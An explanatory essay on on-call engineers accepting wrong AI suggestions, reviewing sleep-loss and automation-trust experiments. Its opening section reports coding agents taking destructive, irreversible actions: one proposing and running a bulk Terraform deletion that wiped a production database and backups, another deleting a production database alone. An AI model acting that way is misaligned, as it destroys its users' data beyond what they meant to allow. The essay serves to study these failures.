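The most detailed public account of someone accepting a harmful AI suggestion comes from outside Amazon and Meta. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site he runs for people learning data engineering, while working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He was doing planned work alone, not answering a page. He goes through his decisions one by one in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

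Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform keeps a "state file", a record of everything it manages. He was adding a new project on a new laptop, and to save money he wanted the project to share resources with his existing course platform. Claude correctly advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing platform and planned to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. He noticed, but the agent was already creating the resources because he had turned off its requests for permission. He stopped it and told it to delete only the new resources, leave production alone and show him a list first.

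While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it into the folder that Terraform was using. Terraform's record now described the live platform. The agent then proposed deleting everything in the record with a single command instead of removing items one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. The command deleted the database and the backups attached to it. AWS had kept a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to make available.

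The proposal would have been harmless a few minutes earlier, when the record contained only duplicates. Grigorev relied on what he had known to be true then and saw no reason to check again. He had earlier asked for a list of what would be deleted, but he accepted the faster method without a new one, which would probably have exposed the mistake. During an incident, a check may also go out of date before anyone acts on it.

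Grigorev's skill did not prevent the error either. He teaches Terraform and says he knew the project very well: "Wake me up at night, I'll make the change." He attributes the error partly to overconfidence and does not mention being tired. He does not blame Claude, but he says he would not have made this mistake by hand, because he would not have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run the command. The AI carried out a step that he would normally have done himself, and he lost track of its effect.

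Grigorev's account is one man's recollection, published on the website of a company that sells incident-management software, but it is far more useful than either company's statement for understanding why a person agreed. Short retellings leave this out. For example, TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* summarises the case as an agent inadvertently deleting a database and does not mention that Grigorev agreed.

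Later in 2026, the best-known failures involved agents acting alone. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. No one had followed bad advice in that case. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects something worse for on-call engineers. His *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) describes agents that try to fix a complex incident, make it worse and bring in people only afterwards. Those people would face the problem that Reed described with older automation, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. In August Hochstein still described this as a future incident. No full published review of an on-call engineer following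 a wrong AI suggestion appears to exist.

### The limits of incident reports

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often engineers follow wrong advice. Suppose a company's engineers receive 500 wrong AI answers in a month. They might catch 499 and cause an outage by following the last, or they might follow all 500 and cause an outage with only one. Outsiders would see one outage in either case, so they couldn't tell very careful engineers from engineers who don't check at all.

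Amazon and Meta have not published how many similar AI answers were right, or how many wrong ones engineers caught. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the engineer in the wiki case was careless or had reasonably relied on a tool that was nearly always correct. The lack of data also weakens Amazon's statement about the Kiro disruption that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test whether they are, Amazon would need error rates for work done with and without the tools.

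The people who supplied the details also have a stake in how the events are seen. Amazon sells Kiro and has spent heavily on AI, and the employees spoke to the Financial Times during large rounds of job cuts. Outsiders cannot check either side's version against a full internal review.

Details change when others summarise the reports. The OECD keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, with summaries that it labels as AI-generated. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes "unauthorized changes" by Kiro, although the Financial Times had reported that engineers allowed Kiro to make changes. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes the agent as acting without approval and omits the employee who made the change. A researcher who counted commission errors from these summaries would miss the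 one at Meta. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* mentions that an employee reportedly followed the advice, but it is based on a single news article.

Companies' own postmortems could develop the same problem. Hochstein argues in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* that mistakes in AI-written reports are more dangerous than mistakes in AI diagnoses. Engineers find out that a diagnosis is wrong because the service stays broken, but a mistake in a report has no immediate effect. Someone who used AI to save effort on writing the report may also not put much effort into checking it.

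The reports contain only hints about whether fatigue played a role. The Financial Times reported that several Amazon engineers blamed job cuts for a daily increase in "Sev2" incidents, which need a rapid response. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages, and nothing links this workload to the engineer who followed the wiki advice. The Meta incident involved a question on a discussion forum, which suggests ordinary work more than an emergency, though this is a guess. Both engineers may have been fully rested. Even when someone approves a wrong suggestion at 3 a.m., the hour alone does not prove that tiredness was the reason. A useful postmortem would record how long the engineer had been awake, when the page arrived, and what the engineer looked at before acting.

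## Two experiments on long wakefulness and automated advice

In two experiments, researchers gave automated advice to people who had been awake for most of a day and a night, and recorded how often the participants followed the advice when it was wrong. Tired people were no more likely than rested people to follow wrong advice in either experiment. In the Berlin experiment, they followed it far less often. In the US Navy experiment, the rate fell slightly or not at all.

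Both experiments concern long wakefulness, not the grogginess that follows waking. Dana had slept for three hours before she was paged, so the results apply more directly to someone like Sam, an invented colleague who got up at 8 a.m. and is still working at 4 a.m. on an outage that began the evening before.

### The Berlin experiment

The psychologists who ran the space-capsule experiment had published a version with sleep loss a year earlier, in 2011. Thirty-two engineering students used the same simulator. When a fault set off an alarm, the student had to find the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair took a minute, and meanwhile someone had to control the failing part by hand. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stayed red.

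Half the students had the aid that only named the fault, and half had the one that also carried out the repair and the manual control once the student agreed. Students could check either aid against tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds after a click. As side tasks, they had to write down a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

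Each student did one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart and in either order. They got up at 8 a.m. the morning before the night session, so they had been awake for 20 hours when it began. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was available only in the middle three. It diagnosed all 18 faults correctly in the first session and the first 18 in the second, then got one wrong. Sixteen students encountered this error during the day and 16 at night.

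Seven of the 16 day students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with only one of the 16 night students. The type of aid made no detectable difference.

Students also checked more at night throughout the experiment. They took 22.7 seconds on average from the alarm to their first repair order, against 19.6 by day, and opened 97% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, against 92%. The extra time could mean only that they were slower, since their reaction times on a separate test were about 5% longer. The readings are better evidence of more checking, because slowness alone would not lead students to open more of them.

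Students with an aid chose the right repair the first time for more than 98% of faults, and the researchers found no difference between day and night, so the tired students were not rejecting advice indiscriminately.

The rise from 92% to 97% can explain such a large drop in errors because the day average combines two groups of students who checked at different rates. The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings across the aided blocks, and they checked less as the session went on. The other nine had opened 94.9%. When the wrong diagnosis came, the seven opened 61.5% of the necessary readings and the nine opened all of them. At night, all the students kept checking at a high rate. In the capsule experiment, most of those who went wrong had opened all the evidence and misjudged it. The Berlin sleep result is therefore better evidence about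 skipped checks than about misread ones.

### How much depends on a few students

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the time of day made no difference. Eight of the 32 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the test assumes that the same eight would have done so at any hour. There are 10,518,300 ways to choose eight people from 32. In 183,040 of them, seven come from the day group and one from the night group, and in another 12,870 all eight come from the day group. Counting the equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles the total to 391,820, or 3.7% of all the ways, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

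The researchers' analysis of variance gave a p-value below 0.02, but that method is better suited to measurements than to yes-or-no outcomes in small groups. Fisher's test would give 0.11 if one more night student had followed the wrong diagnosis, or 0.08 if one fewer day student had. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about 7 to 61 percentage points, so the true effect could be fairly modest or very large.

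The day rate is better supported than the night rate. In the capsule experiment, which did not involve sleep loss, 18 of 42 students with an aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, almost the same as the day rate of seven out of 16. The night rate comes from a single group, and one error among 16 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%.

### What the extra care cost

Students rated their effort higher at night, and some of that effort came at the expense of the side jobs. By day, an aid let them respond to the icon a little faster, in 1.91 seconds on average instead of 2.01. At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid, but they recorded the carbon dioxide readings about as reliably as by day.

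In an outage, the equivalent of the icon might be a second alert. Sam could avoid a commission error by checking the assistant's diagnosis thoroughly, but still risk an omission error if he is slow to notice that refunds have stopped too.

In the fifth block, when the aid was no longer available, students whose aid had been doing the repairs took considerably longer to identify faults at night than by day, while those whose aid had only named the fault had no greater difficulty at night. Both groups were equally short of sleep, so tiredness alone does not explain the difference between them. The evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 for the combined effect of aid, block and time of day, and there were only 16 students in each group.

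Until then, the aid that did the repairs had been the better one at night. Its users found faults as quickly as they did by day, while the other group was slower at first. The researchers link the later trouble to earlier findings that people lose track of what a system is doing when automation runs more of it. This happened after two hours with the aid, so it is a different problem from losing skills over months. If Sam's assistant has been restarting services since 2 a.m. and then becomes unavailable, perhaps because the outage has spread to it, he may work more slowly than if he had been typing the commands himself.

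### Compensatory control

Hockey's theory of compensatory control explains much of this pattern. In this theory, people compare how a task is going with how they want it to go, and they close small gaps through routine corrections that take little effort. Sleep loss makes the gap larger. Once routine corrections no longer close it, a person can either put in more effort or accept a lower standard. More effort protects the main task, but it is unpleasant and hard to keep up, and it takes attention away from less important work. Accepting a lower standard may mean working more slowly, gathering less information or using a simpler method.

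Fatigue then appears more in secondary tasks, effort ratings and shortcuts than in the main task. The Berlin students' repairs, slower clicks and higher effort ratings all fit this pattern.

The students' extra checking fits less easily with earlier work by Hockey and colleagues, in which people who had lost a night's sleep gathered less information while supervising a simulated system. The Berlin researchers thought their students might save effort in the same way but found the opposite.

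The theory is consistent with this result if the students regarded checking as part of the main task. They had reason to, because the researchers had told them to check every diagnosis and a wrong repair meant more manual work. But this explanation came after the result, and if the students had checked less, the theory could have explained that as a short cut. A fairer test would set priorities beforehand, for example by telling half the participants that accuracy mattered most and the other half that speed did, and then keep both groups awake.

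The Berlin researchers suggested two other reasons for the extra checking. One was that sleep loss makes people less willing to take risks, as two earlier studies had found. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, however, cites experiments in which short sleep made people take more risks, value rewards less when they required effort, and rely more on mental short cuts. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* gives an example of such a short cut, in which people who had not slept rated the quality of an unattractive refrigerator lower than rested people did. A tired engineer might similarly judge an assistant's diagnosis by how well it is presented, though the people in that study were not judging advice.

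The other suggestion was that checking gave sleepy students something to do and so helped them stay awake. If so, the result holds only when the work is fairly quiet. Sam might check more during a slow hour waiting for a database to recover, but not when three colleagues are asking him questions.

### The Navy experiment

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested trained service members instead of students. The researchers analysed data from 36 of the 41 participants because they could not confirm that the other five had stayed awake. Participants scrolled through sonar images of the sea floor, marked objects that matched a target type, and rated their confidence in each one from 1 to 5. An automated aid drew dashed circles around possible targets, and the participant accepted or rejected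 each one. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. Its exact accuracy is secret, but it was the same in every session.

Everyone did four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, without caffeine or naps. They worked without the aid in one of the first two sessions and with it in the other three. A model based on wrist-sensor data estimated average alertness at 83 out of 100 before the first session and 58 before the last. Scores below 70 count as impaired.

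These are the average results with the aid:

| | Alert (7 a.m. or 6 p.m.) | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 82% | 73% | 73% |
| Wrong circles accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Time taken | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The false-alarm rates look high because the researchers counted a correct rejection only when someone correctly labelled another type of target or rejected a wrong circle. They left out all the empty sea floor that people rightly ignored. *Metacognitive sensitivity* measures how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

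The experiment cannot show that the aid protected tired people's performance, because nobody worked without the aid while tired. Alert participants found about as many targets without it (78.7%) as with it (79.4%). In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, trained people also kept up their performance through a similar night with no aid. Smith and colleagues therefore think expertise and practice are more likely to explain why performance held up.

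The first day's results support practice as an explanation for the improvement. People who worked without the aid at 7 a.m. averaged 105 minutes, while those who did so at 6 p.m., in their second session, averaged 73. With the aid, the false-alarm rate was 87% at 7 a.m. and 77% at 6 p.m. Much of the improvement had therefore happened before anyone lost sleep. The participants may also have hurried through the last session because they wanted to go home.

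Practice also complicates the less welcome results. The average of 0.75 for metacognitive sensitivity combines 0.78 for people who first used the aid at 7 a.m. and 0.71 for those who first used it at 6 p.m. The 6 p.m. figure is already as low as the one for 12:30 a.m., though the two groups were different people and the difference between them could be chance. Part of the decline may therefore come from repetition. Trust might also have fallen because people had seen more of the aid's mistakes, a possibility Smith and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion.

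Fatigue may have weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. Average confidence in correct detections stayed about the same, while average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5. If it did, a team that decides whether to wake a second engineer by asking Sam how sure he is would get a less reliable answer at 4 a.m. than in the afternoon.

The Navy results neither confirm nor contradict the Berlin results on how often people accept wrong advice. Smith and colleagues report that the rate did not change, but their Bayes factor of 1.01 means that the data fit a change and no change about equally well. The Berlin aid also gave students only one wrong diagnosis, after 36 correct ones, whereas the sonar aid made mistakes in every session. An incident assistant that is nearly always right on routine alerts is more like the Berlin aid, while one that is wrong about half the time is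 more like the sonar aid and gives its users less chance to become complacent.

### Advice that people cannot check

The strongest evidence that tired people rely more on advice comes from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), an experiment in which 96 students estimated the flight distance between pairs of European cities. After each guess, the student saw an estimate from one of two advisers and could revise the guess. Students believed the advisers were earlier participants who had ranked 7th and 52nd out of 100 for accuracy.

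Students who had been awake for 24 hours moved 43% of the way towards the advice on average, and rested students moved 34%. If the first guess was 1,000 kilometres and the advice was 1,500, the final answer would be 1,215 for a tired student and 1,170 for a rested one. Most of the difference came from the weaker adviser, whose advice moved tired students 34% of the way and rested students 22%. For the better adviser the figures were 53% and 47%, a gap that could be due to chance.

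Leaning on advice was reasonable here. Tired students' own first guesses were off by 52% on average, compared with 46% for rested students, so they had some reason to doubt themselves. Even the weaker adviser, whose estimates were off by 55%, improved the final answers, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when averaged. Sam doesn't have this advantage because he can't average "roll back" and "don't roll back". If he gives more weight to a poor suggestion, he may carry it out.

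These results are compatible with the Berlin ones. The students estimating distances had nothing to check the advice against, whereas the Berlin students could open any reading with a click. Perhaps tiredness makes people doubt their own judgement, so they check the advice when they can and otherwise defer to it. This is only an inference, since neither experiment varied how easy it was to check. If it is right, Sam's behaviour at 4 a.m. depends heavily on whether he can open and interpret the database charts.

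In Häusser and colleagues' experiment, the students believed the advice came from people, and they received it after making a guess. An incident assistant usually gives its answer first.

### Extra checks that did not help

In the NASA-funded study *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested 49 people on the Berlin simulator at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone awake. The 5 a.m. group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, the 5 a.m. group also took more steps to check it than for the previous, correct one, while the 5 p.m. group did not.

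The extra work had no detectable effect on the result. Accuracy, the share of a person's repair orders that were correct, averaged 89% when the aid was right and 17% when it was wrong, with no clear difference between morning and afternoon. It was 66% on a later fault with no aid. People could often find a fault by themselves, but rarely did when the aid identified the wrong one.

Training may explain the contrast with the Berlin study. The Berlin students practiced for four hours and then passed a 45-minute test. Clegg and colleagues' participants had 30 to 40 minutes of slides and one five-minute practice run. If so, more checking helps only people who know what the readings should look like, and a newly hired engineer would gain less from caution than Sam would. But the two studies also differ in other ways, including how tired the participants were.

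A very small US Army study suggests that tired people may become more sensitive to an aid's quality. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 drone operators in the evening, mostly after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Half had an aid that identified targets with 90% accuracy, and half had one with 70% accuracy. The operators who felt most fatigued trusted the better aid more, and the worse aid less, than less fatigued operators did. But with two aids and three levels of fatigue, each group had only about four people. The operators also rated their fatigue after the mission, so a frustrating aid may have made them feel more tired. Scores on the two standard trust questionnaires did not differ between the aids.

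People can also use an aid less without checking it more. In a longer drone simulation at the University of Central Florida, 131 students worked for two hours on undemanding tasks that left them tired and bored, though not short of sleep. On the harder of two image tasks, they agreed with the aid less and less as time went on, even when it was right 87% of the time. Their own accuracy fell for much of the second hour. The researchers suggested that judging the aid had become one more chore, so the students increasingly ignored it. An engineer who stops following the assistant late in a shift may likewise be ignoring its suggestions rather than checking them, and would then lose the correct ones along with the wrong ones.

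### Noticing that a fix has failed

Sam also has to judge what happens after he accepts a suggestion. If he approves a rollback and the error rate falls for a few minutes, then climbs again, he has to conclude that the diagnosis was probably wrong and look elsewhere. Sleep loss may do more harm at this point than when he first reads the suggestion.

The best-known evidence comes from *Feedback Blunting* (2015), a study in which Washington State University researchers kept 13 people awake for 62 hours while another 13 slept normally. Participants saw a series of numbers and had to learn, from imaginary wins and losses, which ones to respond to. They had less than a second for each decision. The researchers then reversed the rule without warning. Ferguson reports in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* that rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while sleep-deprived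 people had almost no success even after 40.

The sleep-deprived group also had smaller skin responses to wins and losses, a sign of a weaker emotional reaction. Lapses of attention did not explain their failure to adapt, and a test of working memory found no significant impairment. The researchers concluded that a tired person may register an error but be little influenced by it when making the next choice. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, a review, suggests a related explanation, that sleep loss makes it harder to connect a choice with its outcome. The review also notes that most studies have found sleep loss to have little effect on logical reasoning.

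Harrison and Horne (2000) made a similar distinction in an earlier review, *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*. People who miss a night's sleep can still do complex rule-based tasks, apparently because the tasks interest them and they try harder. They do worse at dealing with the unexpected, revising plans, ignoring distractions and communicating. The Berlin task was mostly rule-based, with a short list of possible faults and a known set of readings for checking each. An outage may begin that way, but if the first fix fails, engineers may have to deal with the unexpected and revise their plans. Hans Van Dongen, one of the Washington State researchers, says in the interview *Sleep Loss Impairs Decision Making* that well-practised work can continue through sleep loss with occasional errors, but that changing circumstances cause the biggest problems.

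Sixty-two hours is far longer than almost any engineer stays awake for an incident. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*, tested 34 people after 31.5 hours awake and 15 rested people. Participants pressed one button when a particular letter followed another, and a different button for every other pair. Partway through, the researchers changed the pair, this time telling the participants. The tired group responded correctly to 85% of the new pairs, against 95% for the rested group, so most of them did adapt. However, they still responded to the old pair as the target 11% of the time, against 1% for the rested group.

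These participants had been awake for half as long as the earlier group and knew about the change, so it is impossible to tell which difference helped them. The problem may occur without extreme wakefulness, though. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people were already using negative feedback less well eight hours into sleep deprivation.

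During an outage, engineers rarely get a clear signal that the rule has changed. In the Berlin simulator, a red light showed that a repair had been wrong. Sam sees an error rate that drops from 6% to 3% and then drifts back up, which could mean a failed fix, a slow recovery or a second fault. The assistant's note about release 412 is still on his screen and, like the old pair of letters, may keep drawing him back. The Berlin researchers measured whether people accepted a wrong diagnosis, but not how long they kept to it after the evidence pointed against it.

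### From the simulator to an outage

The Berlin result is encouraging for on-call work, but the experiment's conditions were unusually favourable to checking. The students knew the aid could be wrong, and the researchers had explicitly warned them to check it. The students had also practised diagnosing eight faults by hand. Engineers often get no such training with a new assistant, and the note that arrives with an alert may not include a reminder to check.

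Checking was also quick. A student could open every necessary reading and order a repair in under half a minute, and the extra care at night added about three seconds. Sam might have to run a query in one tool, open a chart in another and message the team that owns the database, which could take ten minutes while customers are unable to pay. Nobody has told him which readings would be enough, either. The students' willingness to check more carefully when tired may not extend to checks that take this long.

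The workload was also modest. Each block had six or seven faults in 40 minutes, one at a time, with two simple side jobs. The Berlin researchers say the extra checking might occur only when overall workload is fairly low. A major outage is often busiest in its first hour and quieter later, so the result may apply better to the long wait for recovery than to the initial rush.

The students who checked so carefully were tired but not exhausted. Their average sleepiness at night was 4.67 on a scale from 1 to 7. They had slept normally before the day began and had not been awake for an extreme length of time. But the night session fell at the worst point in the body's daily rhythm. Clegg and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which performance losses from sleep deprivation were three times as large during the body's night as during its day.

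A short nap during a long incident would help Sam, but perhaps not enough. Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026) found a partial recovery in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*. Sam would also have to get past the impairment that follows waking.

Many on-call engineers sleep five or six broken hours several nights in a row, rather than staying up all night once. The findings cited earlier on risk, effort and mental short cuts concern this kind of restricted sleep. They suggest that tired people check less, whereas the Berlin result suggests that they check more. Neither the Berlin nor the Navy researchers tested people after several such nights, when an engineer may have stopped noticing how tired he is and would have less reason to compensate for it.

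## Being woken by a page

Unlike Sam, Dana was asleep until the page arrived, so she reads the assistant's note during sleep inertia. People in this state are slow, and in one small experiment they also coped badly with misleading information and a sudden change of plan. A larger experiment found no sign that a first answer influences them more than it influences fully awake people.

### The first half hour

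After waking, some parts of the brain recover faster than others. Kovac, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, describe scans in which blood flow returned to the deep regions that support consciousness within about five minutes. Blood flow to the front of the brain, which people need for more demanding thought, took 20 to 30 minutes to return. An engineer woken by a page can therefore talk, type and acknowledge the page well before they can think clearly.

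Attention, working memory, reasoning and decision-making are all worse just after waking. The impairment usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to wear off, though some studies have found performance still improving two hours after waking. *Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 70 studies for the European Union's aviation safety agency, which wanted to know how soon a pilot could take over after a rest. In 36 of the 45 studies that measured duration, the impairment was gone within 35 minutes, and the review advised the agency to plan on 35 minutes. Nearly all the studies tested healthy volunteers in laboratories.

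Being woken reduces speed more than accuracy. Of 21 studies that compared the two, 20 found speed at least as badly affected, and many found no loss of accuracy. In *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance* (2013), Santhi, Groeger and colleagues found the same pattern in 11 people. Waking also impaired their alertness and sustained attention more than their working memory and mental arithmetic. But other researchers have found that harder tasks are affected more, and the studies that Fischer and colleagues reviewed were evenly split on this question. So it is unclear whether Dana will have more trouble keeping her eyes on a chart or working out what it means.

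If Dana only becomes slower, she can compensate by taking her time. But most of these studies used short, simple tests, and only two of the 70 tested how people make decisions in a simulated emergency. In one, people woken twice during the night sent fire engines and helicopters to a simulated wildfire. In the first three minutes, roughly when Dana reads the assistant's note, they performed about half as well as at their best. They had recovered most of the loss after 20 minutes, but were still slightly below their best after 30.

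### Deep sleep, the hour and earlier sleep loss

Researchers usually name three things that make sleep inertia worse. The first is waking from deep sleep, when the brain produces mostly slow waves. Some of this slow activity continues after waking, so someone who was deeply asleep starts further from full alertness. The second is waking at the body's night-time low, when the body clock is still promoting sleep. This is roughly 3 to 5 a.m. for a person who normally sleeps from 11 to 7. The third is earlier sleep loss, which increases the pressure to stay asleep.

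The evidence that people perform worse when woken from deep sleep is weaker than commonly believed. In Fischer and colleagues' review, six of the 12 studies that looked for a link found one. *Time course of sleep inertia dissipation in human performance and alertness* (1999) reports no effect of sleep stage, but most of its participants woke from lighter stages or from dreaming sleep, so it was a poor test of the effect of deep sleep. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues describe 24 people who slept in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. They made more driving errors when woken from medium or deep sleep to take over than when they had already been awake.

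Sleep loss has a clearer effect. In one laboratory experiment, people allowed eight hours of sleep per 24 recovered from sleep inertia in 10 to 20 minutes, while those allowed 5.6 hours were still impaired after 70 minutes. The sleep-restricted group performed worse on waking but recovered no more slowly. The time of day at which people woke also affected their initial performance but not their rate of recovery. In a hospital study, junior doctors who had slept for an average of 2.2 hours on call had slower reactions for an hour after waking.

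Dana's page arrives just after 3 a.m., at about the body's night-time low. Deep sleep comes mostly early in the night, and she went to bed at midnight, so she may already be past most of it. If this is her first night on call, she may have no sleep debt. By the fifth night she probably has some, and a half-hour wait may no longer be long enough.

### Feeling awake

An engineer woken by a page cannot rely on how alert she feels. In 23 of the 30 studies that compared people's ratings of their own state with their performance, the two did not match. Sometimes people felt sleepier than their performance suggested, and sometimes they felt fine but performed badly.

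The stress of being paged can also feel like alertness. Tomzig and colleagues found that drivers woken from medium or deep sleep had raised heart rates while their brains still showed the slow activity of sleep. In related simulator experiments, woken drivers all took back control within the 15 seconds allowed, but then strayed in their lane by as much as 25 centimetres for three to five minutes. In the same simulator, drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% had strayed by 5 centimetres. Many companies track how quickly engineers acknowledge a page, but an engineer who responds quickly may still be impaired by sleep.

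### Does a first answer pull harder on someone just woken?

*Anchoring* is the tendency to make estimates that are too close to a number one has just seen or heard. People guess that Gandhi died younger if they are first asked whether he died before or after the age of 9 than if they are asked about a higher number, even though 9 is absurd. One explanation is that people adjust from the first number only until they reach a plausible answer, so they stop too soon. Adjusting takes effort, so a groggy person should stop even sooner.

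Frech, Häusser and colleagues (2022), in *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, tested this prediction on 104 students and staff at a German university. They randomly assigned them to receive a phone call between 2:30 and 4:00, either at night or in the afternoon. Everyone then opened an emailed link and immediately answered an online questionnaire. The night group had been asleep for about 2.4 hours on average, judging by their usual bedtimes.

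The questionnaire contained 12 anchoring tasks. In four, participants saw a number and then estimated a quantity, such as the population of Rome or the height of Kilimanjaro. In another four, they played a buyer who received a first offer, for example for a house or a car, and made a counteroffer. In the last four, they produced their own starting number and adjusted from it to estimate a quantity such as the freezing point of vodka. The researchers used ten anchor levels, from low to high, in the tasks where they supplied the anchor.

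The calls had the intended effect on how people felt. On scales from 1 to 7, the night group rated their sleepiness at 5.25, compared with 3.21 for the afternoon group, and their mental effort at 3.67, compared with 4.31. Anchoring occurred in seven of the eight tasks with a supplied number and was stronger in the negotiations than in the estimates.

Waking people did not make anchoring stronger. The night group moved as far from the anchors as the afternoon group did, whether the researchers had supplied the number or the participants had chosen it. The groups differed in how strongly the anchor influenced them in only one task, estimating how many babies are born in Germany each day, and there the afternoon group was more anchored. The data fitted the hypothesis that waking makes no difference to anchoring better than the alternative, by about 4 to 77 times in the tasks with supplied numbers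 and about 2 to 5 times in those with self-chosen numbers.

An AI diagnosis such as "Release 412" also gives Dana a first answer before she has formed her own view, and she may not move far enough from it. The experiment resembles her situation in that the participants were at home, had agreed to a date for the call and went straight from the phone to a screen. Its results give some reason to doubt that a groggy engineer will cling to the first suggestion more than an alert one would. However, the anchors influenced both groups, so the results give no reason to expect either engineer to resist the suggestion.

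However, the participants had nothing to check. Someone who does not know the population of Rome gains little by thinking about it for another minute, so the night group's lower effort may not have made their answers worse. Dana does have evidence to check, and if she puts in less effort, she may never open the database charts that would show her the diagnosis is wrong. The participants also gave numerical answers, which people can adjust a little at a time, whereas Dana has to drop one cause and look for another. Frech and colleagues note that their tasks were simple and that sleep inertia may do more harm in complex ones.

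### Officers woken for a simulated attack

The second emergency experiment in Fischer and colleagues' review used a more complex task. Twenty junior reserve officers had 15 minutes to plan, on paper, a response to a surprise attack. Ten had slept for about three hours and began at 3:06 a.m., six minutes after waking. The other ten had slept for 7.5 hours and began at 8:36 a.m., more than an hour after waking. None of them knew what was coming. The briefing mixed relevant, irrelevant and misleading information, and an update halfway through forced them to change tactics.

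Eight of the ten woken officers failed, against three of the ten who had slept longer. Four of the woken officers could not cope with the update at all, while everyone in the other group could. The woken officers were worse at using their forces and the available cover, and at picking out relevant information. Their well-practised skills, such as recognising threats and preparing an operation, did not decline.

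With ten people in a group, these numbers are uncertain. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference in overall failures and 0.09 for the difference in coping with the update. The differences in the three weaker skills were statistically significant. The researchers deliberately created a worst case by combining sleep inertia with short sleep and the body's night-time low, so it is unclear how much each contributed. This matters less for on-call work than it would in a laboratory, because a 3 a.m. page usually involves all three.

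Frech and colleagues' night group faced much the same combination, but their estimates were no worse. The contrast is probably due to the tasks, since the officers had to sort good information from bad and then abandon a plan they had nearly finished. Dana must also notice that the timing of release 412 is a weak clue, and start again if she rolls it back and the errors return. Neither experiment included advice from a machine, and there appears to be no study in which newly woken people received a wrong automated diagnosis that they could check. For now, the most likely danger is that Dana will miss or misjudge the evidence against the note, rather than trust the note more because she is groggy.

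### Avoiding sleep inertia

*A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) recommends that organisations first try to avoid sleep inertia, then reduce it, and finally guard against errors by people who still have it. The paper draws mainly on research with firefighters and ambulance crews, but it mentions engineers among the workers at risk.

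The surest way to avoid it is to stop waking people. A company with offices in London and Sydney can send London's 3 a.m. pages to Sydney, where it is around the middle of the day. Dana's shop probably cannot afford that. A cheaper option is to stagger sleep so that one person is always awake for critical tasks, but whoever stays up will get Sam's kind of tiredness instead.

A third option is to give people time to wake up fully before they do anything important. Kovac and colleagues suggest 30 minutes, at least for non-urgent incidents. Aviation guidance tells pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, the first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking. Seven passengers were injured in the event that followed, and the incident report named sleep inertia as the main cause.

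Taking half an hour to wake up before acting on a 3 a.m. outage may do little harm. Suppose Dana's shop gets 400 checkout attempts an hour at night and 5% of them fail. Waiting 30 minutes would lose about ten orders, and some of those customers will try again. Rolling back release 412 would bring back the bug that charged customers twice. If the failure rate climbs to 20%, the same wait would lose about 40 orders, so Dana should keep watching the rate while she wakes up.

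Her team could decide in advance, during the day, what she may do alone and what can wait:

| Action after the 3:12 page | Can it wait 30 minutes? | Second, awake person? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the page and check how many customers are affected | No | No |
| Post a prepared notice that some payments are failing | No | No |
| Roll back release 412 | Yes, while failures stay near 5% | Yes, because it removes a fix |
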